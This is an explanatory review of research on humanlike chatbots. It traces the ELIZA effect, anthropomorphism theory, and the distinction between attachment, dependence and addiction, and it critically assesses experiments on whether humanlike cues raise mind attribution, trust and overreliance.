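# Attachment to and overreliance on humanlike AI, and their effect on users' goals and task performance

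## Humanlike chatbots, attachment and overreliance: the terms and the claim

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities, such as thoughts, feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. People are more prone to anthropomorphize chatbots than most other machines, because until recently only people could hold a conversation. Psychologists and computer scientists worry that users who see a mind in the program may grow attached to it, and may also trust its answers more than is warranted. Either could leave users worse at what they set out to do. Current chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), systems trained on large amounts of text to generate language, but the worry dates back to a 1960s program that did not use an LLM.

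### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA for a shared mainframe that people used through a typewriter. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained the program's method by imagining a foreigner with a good ear who knows very little English and wants to seem sympathetic. The foreigner hears "I am very unhappy these days", understands only "I am", and asks how long the speaker has been very unhappy these days. He can reply this way to any sentence that begins with "I am".

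The program scans the typed sentence for keywords, each of which may have a rank, and drops a lower-ranked keyword when it finds a higher-ranked one. A decomposition rule then splits the sentence into parts, and a reassembly rule builds a reply from them. For example, the decomposition rule (0 YOU 0 ME), where each 0 stands for any number of words, splits "It seems that you hate me" into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The reassembly rule (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU) then inserts the third part into a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you".

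When a sentence contains no keyword, the program prints an empty remark or a reply it prepared earlier. At the end of the best-known sample dialogue, a woman types the single word "Bullies", and the program prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend having made her come there. She had mentioned the boyfriend near the start. The program printed the question because "Bullies" was not a keyword, though it reads like a therapist's insight.

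The rules for this dialogue came from a script named DOCTOR, which imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly reflects the patient's words back. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a therapist can plausibly act as if he knew nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum stressed that the patient supplies this assumption, so the sense of being understood comes from the user.

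Weizenbaum's most famous evidence is an anecdote about his secretary, which he told in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967). She had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew that it was a machine. One day she asked to try it, and after typing a few sentences she turned round and asked him to leave the room. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he drew a much stronger conclusion from such reactions, writing that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

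This is thin evidence because it concerns one woman and one request. She may have felt that the program understood her, or she may just not have wanted her employer to read her conversation. Weizenbaum also told first-time users to imagine a personal problem, pretend that they were talking to a psychiatrist, and never drop the role. People who follow such instructions will look as if they believe in the therapist whether or not they do. The sample dialogue is also an unreliable record of anybody's behaviour. Eliza Archaeology's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) reports several versions of it in the archive and signs that someone tidied it by hand before publication. The paper adds that later writers have often confused the secretary with the unnamed "young lady" of the dialogue.

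This tendency became known as the ELIZA effect. In 1995, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described it as people's readiness to read far more understanding than they should into strings of symbols that a computer puts together. Near the end of his 1966 article, Weizenbaum had remarked that when a computer seems to understand, its judgment may also seem to deserve belief. He thought this was dangerous at a time when people were starting to base important decisions on computer output.

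### Why people see minds in machines

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of recent literature, distinguish how designers build a system from how people interpret it. Designers can give a chatbot humanlike cues, which are features that encourage anthropomorphism, such as a name, a voice, a face, emotional language or the use of "I". Whether a user then anthropomorphizes the chatbot depends partly on the user.

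The standard psychological account of anthropomorphism is the three-factor theory that Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo published in 2007. It holds that people know humans, especially themselves, better than anything else, so they draw on that knowledge first to make sense of something unfamiliar. They do this more readily the more the thing resembles a person. Two motives also affect the tendency. One is the wish to understand and predict their surroundings, which makes people anthropomorphise an erratic machine more than a reliable one. The other is the wish for company, so the theory predicts that lonely people will see more humanity in pets, gadgets and gods. This complicates research on chatbots, because if loneliness makes people both see a mind in a chatbot and want its company, the two will correlate in a survey even if neither affects the other.

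Freire and colleagues describe an evolutionary argument from Justin Barrett, who studies the cognitive origins of religion. He argues that people detect agents too readily because missing a predator can be fatal, while mistaking a windblown bush for one does little harm. People can perceive agents from very sparse cues. In Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel's classic experiment, viewers of animated triangles and circles described a story of pursuit, conflict and escape.

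People can treat a machine socially without believing that it has a mind. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford found in a series of experiments that people applied social rules to ordinary desktop computers. In one experiment, participants worked with a computer and then rated its performance. Those who gave their ratings on the same computer were kinder than those who used a different computer or paper, much as people are kinder about a colleague when the colleague is the one asking. The participants denied having been polite to a computer. Nass and Youngme Moon concluded that people follow social habits mindlessly, without holding the belief that would justify them. Researchers can therefore infer little about what a user believes a chatbot is from the fact that the user types "thank you" to it.

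Researchers have to ask users about mind attribution, the belief that a system has mental capacities. In 2007, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner had people compare characters including a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a robot on eighteen mental capacities. The answers fell along two dimensions. Agency covered capacities such as planning, memory and self-control, and experience covered hunger, pain, joy and consciousness. God scored high on agency and low on experience, while the baby scored the reverse. Chatbot researchers often call the first dimension *intelligence* and keep *experience* for the second.

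People can believe that a machine is intelligent without believing that it has experiences, and vice versa. For example, a chess player may think an engine is brilliant but feel nothing for it, and an owner may feel sorry for a robotic pet but never ask it for advice. A plausible hypothesis is that belief in a chatbot's intelligence mainly affects whether people take its advice, while belief in its experience mainly affects whether they grow fond of it. A study that combines both beliefs into one "humanlikeness" score cannot test this.

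The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whose view Freire and colleagues discuss, argue that the impression of talking to someone soon collapses with ELIZA but survives with LLMs. Freire and colleagues reply that the accuracy of LLMs can decline over long conversations, and that even perfect consistency would not justify psychological attributions to a chatbot; it might only produce a stronger ELIZA effect. They propose the term linguistic pareidolia, after the habit of seeing faces in clouds, and suspect that knowing one is talking to a computer may not be enough to prevent it. They do not hold that every psychological description of an AI system is wrong. Whether such descriptions are correct matters little for questions about reliance, since even a conscious adviser can give bad advice.

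### Attachment, companionship, dependence and addiction

Research on people's attachment to objects uses the word "attachment" loosely. *Attachment to robots and therapeutic efficiency in mental health*, for example, treats it as a psychological or emotional bond with a thing. By that definition, people are attached to cars and old jumpers, and some are probably attached to chatbots too.

Attachment theory, which John Bowlby and Mary Ainsworth developed to explain the tie between infants and their caregivers, defines attachment more strictly. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) lists four functions of a stable attachment bond. The person wants to stay close to the figure, turns to it in distress (a "safe haven"), gains the security to explore from it (a "secure base"), and suffers when separated from it. Opening an app after a bad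 day resembles the safe-haven function, but this alone doesn't show attachment, because people also seek comfort in things like wine without having an attachment bond with them.

Companionship, or friendly company, requires less, and chatbots can provide some of it. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, drew on fifty years of research on close relationships and found that interactions between users and chatbots have some of the characteristic features of these relationships: frequent and varied conversation, mutual influence, and replies that users perceive as supportive.

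Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort or mood so much that the user finds it hard to do without. Hours of use are a poor measure of it. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that the same amount of use can go with casual enjoyment, some extra reassurance, or a central role in how a person manages distress. Addiction is a narrower term. Dolan lists its signs as losing control over the habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, and continuing despite conflict and real harm. A person can depend on a chatbot for reassurance every evening without showing any of these signs.

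Researchers have not kept attachment and addiction separate. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a 2026 scoping review of "problematic AI use", includes a paper that defines generative AI addiction as a state of excessive attachment in which people find it difficult to stop using the system. Under that definition, any link found between attachment and addiction is partly due to one being defined in terms of the other. Robotics research has a similar problem. In *Exploring Emotional Connections*, Mitchell and Jeon reviewed 30 studies of emotional bonds between people and robots and argued that such work rarely rests on an established theory of attachment.

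In 2026 Onour Impram of Marmara University, Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University and colleagues applied these distinctions to studies of robots and chatbots, examining what the studies had measured, regardless of the label the researchers had used. Their critical review in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports* covers literature from 2010 to 2025 and rests on 12 original studies, ten peer-reviewed and two preprints. Dolan reported on the review for the psychology news site PsyPost on 2 December. Impram and colleagues concluded that people form personally meaningful connections with these machines, but that the 12 studies do not show either attachment in the full sense or a distinct behavioural addiction. They describe a wide spectrum of involvement, with no single path from warm feelings to clinical disorder.

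One of the 12 shows how the shortfall arises. Replika is a companion app, meaning a chatbot sold for friendship, romance or emotional support. In a survey of students who used it, 90 per cent reported loneliness and 90 per cent felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. These figures don't show whether the students would be distressed to lose the app, or whether it made them bolder elsewhere in life.

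The logs of the review's original database search had not survived, so its authors rechecked every source, dropped two and added one they had overlooked. They do not claim that the set is exhaustive, and it covers robots as well as software, so fewer than 12 of the studies concern chatbots. "Falls short of showing" describes the studies' evidence, which depends on what they measured. If researchers never asked about separation, their data cannot show distress at separation, even if participants would have felt it strongly.

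Other researchers do speak of addiction. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes escapist roleplay, pseudosocial companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes". According to PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*, the researchers analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 online boards and matched what users described, such as preoccupation and failed attempts to quit, to established criteria for behavioural addiction. This is good evidence that some people feel unable to control their chatbot use, but it cannot show how many, because people who post about quitting are not a random sample and nobody examined them clinically.

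Sources are similarly split on attachment. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* presents attachment as the framework that explains how chatbots create deep emotional bonds. Waseda University, announcing a new scale for people's attachment tendencies towards AI, cautioned that the results "do not mean that humans are currently forming genuine emotional attachments to AI". *Rethinking human-AI "attachment" in family systems (2026)* replies to McDaniel and colleagues' argument that interactions with chatbots and digital assistants increasingly resemble attachment processes. It offers alternative explanations, including one from the psychology of learning. If a soothing answer rewards opening the app, a user will open it more often when upset, even without an emotional bond.

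For now, the evidence favors the cautious reading. Fondness, comfort and some compulsive use are well documented, but the full four-part bond has not been demonstrated. Researchers who report "attachment" to chatbots have usually measured only part of that bond.

### Overreliance and underreliance

Reliance means acting on a system's output. Researchers usually measure it as the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the system's. Used alone, this number does not distinguish good reliance from bad, so two others are needed:

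- Overreliance = wrong AI answers that the person accepts ÷ all wrong AI answers
- Underreliance = right AI answers that the person rejects ÷ all right AI answers

For example, a person working alone might get 70 out of 100 questions right, each with two possible answers. If the person then sees an AI's answer to every question and accepts 95 per cent of its right answers and 75 per cent of its wrong ones, underreliance is 5 per cent and overreliance is 75 per cent. With only two options, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one, so the person's score is the number of right answers accepted plus the number of wrong answers rejected. The table shows this score with a good AI and with a poor one. Halves in the table are averages.

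| | AI right on 80 | AI right on 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 76 | 47.5 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 15 | 37.5 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 5 | 12.5 |
| Final answers that match the AI | 91 | 85 |
| **Person's score** | **81** | **60** |

The person gains 11 points with the good AI and loses 10 with the poor one, although their habits are the same. The score drops by 21 points, but the plain match rate falls only from 91 to 85.

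In general, if *a* is the AI's accuracy, *U* underreliance and *O* overreliance, then

score = *a*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *O*).

With the rates above, this becomes 0.25 + 0.70*a*, which equals the unaided 0.70 when *a* is about 0.64. This person would do better without the AI if its accuracy were below that, and overreliance still lowers their score when the AI is accurate enough to help. If they accepted only 30 per cent of the good AI's wrong answers, the score would be 90, well above what either would score alone.

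Someone who ignored the AI would still appear to accept some of its wrong answers, by making the same mistakes. The example uses 30 per cent because a person who is wrong on 30 per cent of questions, and whose errors are unrelated to the AI's, will match 30 per cent of its wrong answers. The AI's influence therefore accounts for only the rise from 30 to 75 per cent. Good experiments account for this by adding a group that works without AI, or by recording each person's own answer first and counting how often they switch. With more than two options, accuracy is lower still, because a person who rejects a wrong answer may choose another wrong one.

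### The claim in four links

The worry about humanlike chatbots can now be stated as a chain:

1. Humanlike cues cause users to attribute a mind to the system.
2. Mind attribution fosters attachment.
3. Mind attribution fosters overreliance.
4. Attachment or overreliance makes users less successful at their own goals.

Each of the four links needs its own evidence, because any one could fail to hold even if the others did. Even if all four held, the overall effect could be tiny. Suppose that giving a chatbot a human name raises mind attribution by 0.3 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of mind attribution raises overreliance by 0.2 standard deviations. In a simple linear model, the name then raises overreliance through mind attribution by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 standard deviations. An experiment would need more than 4,000 people in each group to detect an effect that small reliably.

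The easiest step to test is whether humanlike cues lead people to attribute a mind to a chatbot. Researchers can randomly assign people to a chatbot with or without the cue, then ask what they believe about its mind. They can't infer this belief from polite or chatty behaviour, because people can behave that way towards a computer without believing it has a mind, as Nass's participants did.

Much of the evidence that attributing a mind to a chatbot leads to attachment comes from surveys. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* lists several. In one, by Huang and Huang, anthropomorphising and perceived empathy predicted emotional attachment, which in turn predicted addiction scores, though "predicted" is a statistical term here and doesn't imply which came first. In another, by Xie and colleagues, loneliness, trust and personification were all associated with problematic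 use among Replika users. Dolan mentions a further study in which people who worry about rejection in their human relationships reported more problematic chatbot use, particularly if they saw the AI as humanlike. These results are what we would expect if attributing a mind to a chatbot led to attachment, but also if people came to speak of a chatbot as a person because they had grown fond of it, or if loneliness drove both.

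Many studies of overreliance never measure it. They ask whether users trust a chatbot or intend to keep using it, and users may do both because it is usually right. Only a test with known wrong answers can distinguish overreliance from justified reliance. Even an experiment that found overreliance would leave open whether attributing a mind to the chatbot caused it, since a warm voice may persuade people simply because they like it. The order of attachment and trust is also disputed. *The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism on university students' use* proposes that with conversational AI, attachment leads to trust, which leads to reliance, whereas older theories make trust a precondition of attachment. If attachment does come first, overreliance follows from attachment rather than developing separately. A one-time survey cannot settle the order. Settling it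 requires an experiment or at least repeated measurements over time.

Harm to users' own goals needs separate evidence, because neither overreliance nor attachment necessarily leaves people worse off. Overreliance lowers accuracy by definition whenever the AI is wrong, but a heavily overreliant person can still beat their unaided score if the AI is good enough. A humanlike cue that made people more trusting regardless of whether the AI was right would therefore raise their scores with an accurate chatbot and lower them with an inaccurate one. Attachment involves no such loss by definition. Someone who opened a companion app for company and got it has so far met their goal. To show harm, a study has to measure task performance, meaning how well people achieve a goal they hold or were given, by accuracy, time, completion or learning. Measuring satisfaction is not enough, and the result can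 depend on which goal the study measures. If a student hands in a better essay with a chatbot's help but learns less from writing it, a researcher who grades only the essay will miss the loss in learning.

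## What makes a chatbot seem human: experiments in ten countries

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 3,500 people in ten countries. The researchers tested whether humanlike cues lead people to attribute a mind to a chatbot. They also measured trust, which bears on the claim that humanlike chatbots cause overreliance. Participants chatted live, in their own language, with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers did the work at Google, which sells its own chatbots, but they state that the company had no role in the study's design or analysis.

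### What users notice

In the first experiment, 1,100 people talked to the chatbot for four to five minutes about everyday subjects such as food. Two hundred lived in the United States and 100 each in Germany, Japan, South Korea, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico and Brazil. They knew they were talking to an AI, and the chatbot had instructions not to claim to be human or to have a body or emotions. Participants then rated it on five-point scales, one of which ran from "completely machine-like" to "completely humanlike".

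Almost 68 per cent put the chatbot on the humanlike side of that scale, and 25 per cent put it on the machinelike side. On the other scales, 90 per cent rated it intelligent, 78 per cent empathetic and 75 per cent conscious.

The researchers also asked an open-ended question about what, if anything, had made the chatbot seem human or not. People mostly wrote about the conversation itself. Its flow came up in 32.1 per cent of answers, the chatbot's grasp of the user's perspective in 24.4 per cent, its response speed in 22.5 per cent and its authenticity in 18.4 per cent. Only 8.8 per cent mentioned intelligence and 5.5 per cent empathy. Fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness, morality or a soul.

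Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that people judge human-likeness by how a chatbot converses, and that rating scales may prompt them to endorse traits they would not have come up with on their own. That is plausible, but people were also answering different questions. On the scales they rated what the chatbot was like, whereas in the open question they explained what gave them that impression. Someone who thought the chatbot was conscious because it replied so aptly would tick "conscious" and then write about the replies. The low figure therefore doesn't show that few people believe the chatbot is conscious. We also can't conclude from the high figure that three-quarters do, since "conscious" can mean little more than alert or responsive, and its translations may carry other shades of meaning.

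The percentages from the open answers are also rough. A Google language model sorted the answers under 38 labels. When two researchers sorted 100 people's answers by hand, their average agreement was only 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Other coders might well have put response speed above perspective-taking, but they seem very unlikely to have closed the gap between 32 per cent and 0.5 per cent.

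People in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the chatbot's human-likeness at 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Ratings rose with age up to about 50 and then fell. They did not differ significantly between men and women or between heavy and light users of AI. Some of the gap between countries may arise because populations differ in how readily they choose the ends of a rating scale. Comparing different chatbots within the same country avoids this problem.

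### Four versions of one chatbot

The second experiment made that comparison with 2,400 people, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. The researchers set each of two features to low or high and tested all four combinations (a 2 × 2 design).

One feature was *design characteristics*. In the high setting, the chatbot had a human emoji as its picture and a name, Alex or a local equivalent. It wrote informally, with emojis, and varied the length and timing of its replies. In the low setting, it had a robot emoji and replied quickly, evenly and neutrally. The other feature, *conversational sociability*, was how the chatbot treated the user. In the high setting, it was warm and empathetic, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. In the low setting, it kept to facts and the task.

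| Design characteristics | Conversational sociability | Rise in "humanlike" rating (points out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Baseline |
| High | Low | 0.204 |
| Low | High | 0.181 |
| High | High | 0.386 |

The combined effect (*b* = 0.386, where *b* is the difference in average rating), about 0.32 standard deviations, is almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, so neither feature seems to have strengthened the other. This is good causal evidence that cues make a chatbot seem more human. But each feature combines several cues, so the experiment can't show whether the name, the emojis or the uneven timing caused the effect.

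The cues raised ratings on seven of the ten scales, including those for warmth, feelings and empathy, but did not significantly raise ratings of intelligence, competence or consciousness. In terms of mind attribution, they changed some beliefs about the chatbot's experience but had no detectable effect on beliefs about its intelligence. If people take a chatbot's advice mainly because they believe it is intelligent, a hypothesis that needs a separate test, these cues would probably have little effect on reliance.

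The abstract calls the rise in anthropomorphism reliable across all the countries sampled, which is too strong. On the "humanlike" scale, the most humanlike version had a significant effect in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan. The cues may still have worked in those last three countries. With about 100 people per version in each country, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of 0.40 standard deviations or more. The overall effect was smaller than that, so the results in some countries would probably not have been significant even if the effect had been the same everywhere.

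### The trust game

To measure trust by behaviour, the researchers had participants play a game with the chatbot for money. Each person received 100 points and chose how many to send to the AI. The researchers tripled that amount, and the AI decided how much to return. For example, someone who sent 50 points kept 50, and the AI received 150. That person would finish with 125 points if the AI returned 75, but only 50 if it returned nothing. Participants gained by sending points only if the AI returned more than they had sent, so the researchers used the number sent to measure trust.

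People sent almost the same amount to the most humanlike version as to the least humanlike one. The averages differed by 0.002 standard deviations (*d* = 0.002). A non-significant difference can mean that a study was too small, so the researchers also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out effects larger than a chosen size, here 0.20 standard deviations. For every pair of versions, the tests ruled out an average effect larger than that in either direction.

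With about 600 people per version, the results are compatible with an effect anywhere from roughly −0.11 to 0.11. An indirect effect of about 0.06, like the one in the earlier example of a chatbot's name, falls well within that range. The experiment is evidence against a humanlike manner making people much more trusting on average, but it cannot rule out a small increase in trust.

The game measured whether people would hand points to an AI in the hope of a fair return, which is different from believing what it says about a medicine or a tax rule. The researchers also told participants that the AI's goal was to maximize its own points, so anyone who took this literally should have sent nothing, whatever the chatbot's name or tone. The questionnaire came closer to measuring reliance, since it asked whether people trusted the chatbot's information to be correct, and self-reported trust did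 not rise significantly overall either.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed flat because the cues didn't change how competent people thought the chatbot was. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. In that study, 115 people, mostly young adults, talked to chatbots with different prompts, and 58 of them met versions that varied in warmth and competence. Moving from minimal to maximal warmth raised perceived human-likeness by 1.31 points out of 7, while competence had no significant effect on it. Trust rose by 2.31 points with competence but by only 0.60 with warmth. Warmth may still have raised trust because each participant met every combination, so the coldest versions stood out against the friendlier ones, whereas participants in the ten-country project met just one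 chatbot.

People did engage more with the most humanlike version, sending it more messages than the least humanlike one (*d* = 0.25). Part of this may be because the sociable version asked follow-up questions, which people tend to answer. Writing more in a five-minute chat is also very different from becoming attached to a chatbot. But the increase helps explain why companies build humanlike chatbots. So does a finding from the first experiment, in which 76.2 per cent of participants said they would prefer an AI even more humanlike than the one they had just talked to.

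Other research also finds that humanlike cues have modest effects. The meta-analysis *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (2025) combined experiments on text chatbots from 142 papers, with 41,642 participants, and found an average effect of 0.36 standard deviations. This average covers attitudes, perceptions, feelings, rapport, trust and behaviour, so it does not contradict one large experiment that found no effect on trust.

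### Brazil and Japan

An overall null result can hide opposite effects in different groups, and this may have happened across countries. In Brazil, humanlike versions made people write more, want to use the AI again, see it more as a friend and report more trust in it. In Japan, the version with humanlike design but factual conversation made people less keen to use the AI again, see it less as a friend and report less trust in it. The researchers speculate that people in Japan are more used to humanlike machines, and so expect more of them and notice when their manner is inauthentic.

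These results are weak evidence of a cultural difference. The country analysis covers six outcomes and three humanlike versions in six countries, which makes 108 estimates. Even if the cues had no effect anywhere, about five of these would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance, on average. Each estimate rests on about 100 people per version, and the researchers call the country analysis exploratory. They wrote an analysis plan for the second experiment in advance but never formally registered it because of an upload problem.

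Other research on Japan has had different results. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025), 600 people in Japan and 604 in the United States played trust and cooperation games against either a human or an AI. The Americans cooperated less with the AI than with humans, and felt bad about exploiting humans but not machines. The Japanese participants cooperated with both equally and felt much the same about exploiting either. The meta-analysis *Bridging the trust gap*, which pooled correlations from forty publications, found a stronger link between anthropomorphism and trust in Eastern cultures than in Western ones.

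These findings don't strictly contradict the Japanese result. People could treat an AI as fairly as a person and still dislike a chatbot that uses emojis and a human name, and a correlation across many "Eastern" samples is weak evidence about Japan in particular. But it is too early to conclude that humanlike design raises trust in Brazil and lowers it in Japan. A new experiment with several hundred people per version in each country could settle whether it does.

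### Photo, name and writing style

The ten-country project changed names, pictures and tone together. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) varied them independently in an experiment in which 1,256 people, most of them in the United States, asked a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot had a photo of a man or a picture of a computer, the name David or a bot code, and a friendly style with small talk or a distant, procedural one. The experiment included all eight combinations.

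Writing style made the most difference, raising perceived human-likeness by 0.18 standard deviations. The photo added 0.13, which was borderline statistically significant, and the name added almost nothing (0.005). "Writing style" here includes some non-verbal signals, such as dots that appear while the chatbot "thinks". This order still fits the ten-country project, where people mostly cited the conversation when explaining their impressions in writing. The fully humanlike design scored only 0.35 standard deviations above the fully machinelike one. The eight designs together explained 1.6 per cent of the variation in how human the chatbot seemed, so most of it must have come from elsewhere, including differences between the people.

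The designs had no significant direct effect on trust in the adviser's competence or goodwill. But people who saw the chatbot as more human trusted it more, with correlations of 0.39 for competence and 0.59 for goodwill. Reani and colleagues infer that the cues raise trust indirectly, by making the chatbot seem more human. Their data can't establish this, because they randomized the designs but not how human people thought the chatbot was. People who already like AI may rate a chatbot as both more human and more trustworthy.

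The indirect route remains possible despite the missing direct effect. If the whole correlation with goodwill were causal, the friendly writing style would raise that kind of trust by about 0.18 × 0.59 = 0.11 standard deviations, which an experiment of this size would detect only about half the time. The ten-country project gives stronger evidence against a large effect on trust because it had more people per version and tested for equivalence.

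### Small talk and serious use

The ten-country experiment did not measure overreliance. Participants made small talk about food with a chatbot for four minutes and had no reason to rely on it. They had no task, the chatbot gave no advice that could harm them, and the researchers didn't plant any wrong answers. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues accept that their findings may not carry over to medical or financial advice, or to emotional support in a crisis.

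In two experiments from 2026, people had to make decisions, and the results differed. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six hard factual questions with a chatbot's help, such as which animals other than primates first recognized themselves in a mirror. Each question had four possible answers, and the chatbot got half of the questions wrong. A neutral version gave its answer plainly, while a warm one opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis and emotional language. Participants could check anything online, but the odds of choosing the chatbot's wrong answer were still about twice as high with the warm version (*p* = .030).

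This is direct but fragile evidence that warmth can increase overreliance. The analysis adjusted for ratings that participants gave after seeing the chatbot's answer, such as how hard each question seemed for a chatbot. Warmth may have influenced those ratings, and adjusting for them can distort the estimate. The warm version did not significantly reduce accuracy on the same questions. This is possible because each question had more than one wrong option, so participants could switch from one wrong answer to another. Agreement with right answers also rose by a similar amount, though this increase was just short of significance. This would fit with warmth making people agree more whether or not the chatbot is right.

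The same three researchers found no such effect in a larger experiment. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) asked 407 people in the United Kingdom whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for a fictional city's flood barriers. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and participants decided again. In every version, between 38 and 44 per cent of participants switched from approving the budget to rejecting it. Greetings, praise and emojis did not detectably change this share or people's trust in the assistant. They made the assistant's argument slightly less persuasive when it did not refer to the participant's background.

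The budget question had no correct answer, so this experiment measured reliance rather than overreliance, and participants had nothing to lose by choosing badly. It also lacked a group that read the same counterarguments without an AI, so it can't separate the assistant's effect on switching from that of the arguments. Still, as many people switched with the plain version as with the warm one. The evidence that a humanlike manner causes overreliance in a single session therefore rests mainly on one small experiment, and none of these studies can show what weeks of exposure would do.

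## Belief in a chatbot's mind and willingness to follow its advice

Humanlike cues did not detectably raise trust overall in the ten-country project, perhaps because people follow advisers they think are competent and care little whether those advisers have feelings. Two preregistered studies, from 2025 and 2026, measured both what people believe about the minds of LLMs and how often they follow an AI's answers. Their results therefore bear on this explanation and on how attributing a mind to an AI relates to overreliance.

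### Advice about country populations

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) gave 410 US adults 40 questions such as "Which country has a larger population: Colombia or Germany?" After answering, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could keep their own answer or switch. In a separate task, which about half of them did first, they rated from 1 to 100 how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states, ten related to intelligence (such as knowing, planning and memory) and ten related to experience (such as happiness, fear and guilt). They also rated whether ChatGPT had conscious experiences.

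The advice came from people who had answered the same kind of questions in an earlier study, not from ChatGPT. The researchers matched each new participant with one of ten of these people. This let them control the advice's accuracy and format, but it also meant that the advice, which was right on 62.48 per cent of questions, was no more accurate than the participants' own answers before they saw it, which were right on 62.70 per cent.

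Participants and advice disagreed on 38.57 per cent of questions. Together these averages imply roughly the following split before anyone switched.

| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant right** | 43.3% | 19.4% |
| **Participant wrong** | 19.2% | 18.1% |

Switching to the advice could help only when the participant was wrong and the advice was right, and could hurt only when the reverse was true. These two cases were almost equally common, so a person who always switched would have gained almost nothing. Participants switched in 58.30 per cent of disagreements. The averages imply that they switched about 60 per cent of the time when the advice was right and 57 per cent when it was wrong. This small difference raised their accuracy to 63.08 per cent, which was not a significant improvement.

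Overreliance was high by the usual measure, with participants accepting about 78 per cent of the wrong advice. They would have matched about 48 per cent of it anyway by making the same mistakes, so the advice accounts for the other 30 points. Underreliance was only about 12 per cent.

A real chatbot would probably have answered far more than 62 per cent of these questions correctly, so people who switched because they expected ChatGPT to be accurate about populations were reasoning sensibly, though the advice was falsely labelled as ChatGPT's. They also had little chance to notice that the advice was poor, because it usually matched their own answers. Their rate of switching did not fall between the first 20 questions and the last 20.

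### Intelligence, feeling and consciousness

On average, participants rated ChatGPT's intelligence at 59 out of 100 and its experience, or capacity to feel, at 12. People who rated its intelligence higher took its advice more often. Among those who attributed little feeling to it, each additional 10 points in the intelligence rating was associated with switching to its advice about 3 percentage points more often. At a given intelligence rating, people who attributed more feeling to ChatGPT tended to take its advice slightly less often.

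The result for experience was only just statistically significant (*p* = .042), and the test is less reliable because the researchers collected more data after seeing early results, which raises the chance of a false positive. They had planned for 200 participants, but the result for consciousness was inconclusive, so they registered a second plan to continue up to 500 before exclusions. They therefore also ran Bayesian analyses, which compare how well the data fit competing hypotheses. In these analyses, the data raised the odds that experience belonged in the model by a factor of about 100, and the odds for intelligence by more than 600.

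The link with intelligence makes sense because comparing two populations takes memory and knowledge, and someone who thinks ChatGPT has plenty of both has a reason to defer to it. Being able to feel happiness or guilt doesn't help answer the question. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may even doubt an emotional AI's facts because they see it as volatile, biased or unpredictable.

Another possibility is that machines with feelings make people uneasy. Psychologists have found that people expect machines to plan and calculate but see feeling as human, and that merely describing a computer as able to feel can unnerve them. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026), 193 university students had a short scripted session with an AI counsellor that disclosed nothing about its own experiences, a little, or deep emotions. When the counsellor looked like a machine,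 students felt closer to it after a little disclosure than after none or a lot, and trust followed a similar pattern. When it looked human, they generally rated it more highly the deeper its disclosures were.

This only partly fits the idea of unease. When the machinelike counsellor disclosed a lot rather than a little, students saw it as less humanlike, which statistically accounted for part of the fall in trust. They may have found its confessions unconvincing rather than disturbing. The experiment also suggests that the small negative link with experience may not hold in emotional conversations, where an adviser's capacity to feel could seem relevant. Colombatto and colleagues expect that experience might matter more for advice about relationships or mental health.

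About 43 per cent of participants gave ChatGPT the lowest possible rating for consciousness, and the median rating was 6 out of 100. People who gave higher ratings said they trusted ChatGPT more in general (*r* = 0.25) but were, if anything, less likely to take its advice (*r* = −0.10). The Bayesian analysis was inconclusive about whether this weak negative correlation differed from zero, but it provided strong evidence against a positive one. The data were about 50 times as likely if consciousness ratings and advice-taking were unrelated than if they were positively correlated.

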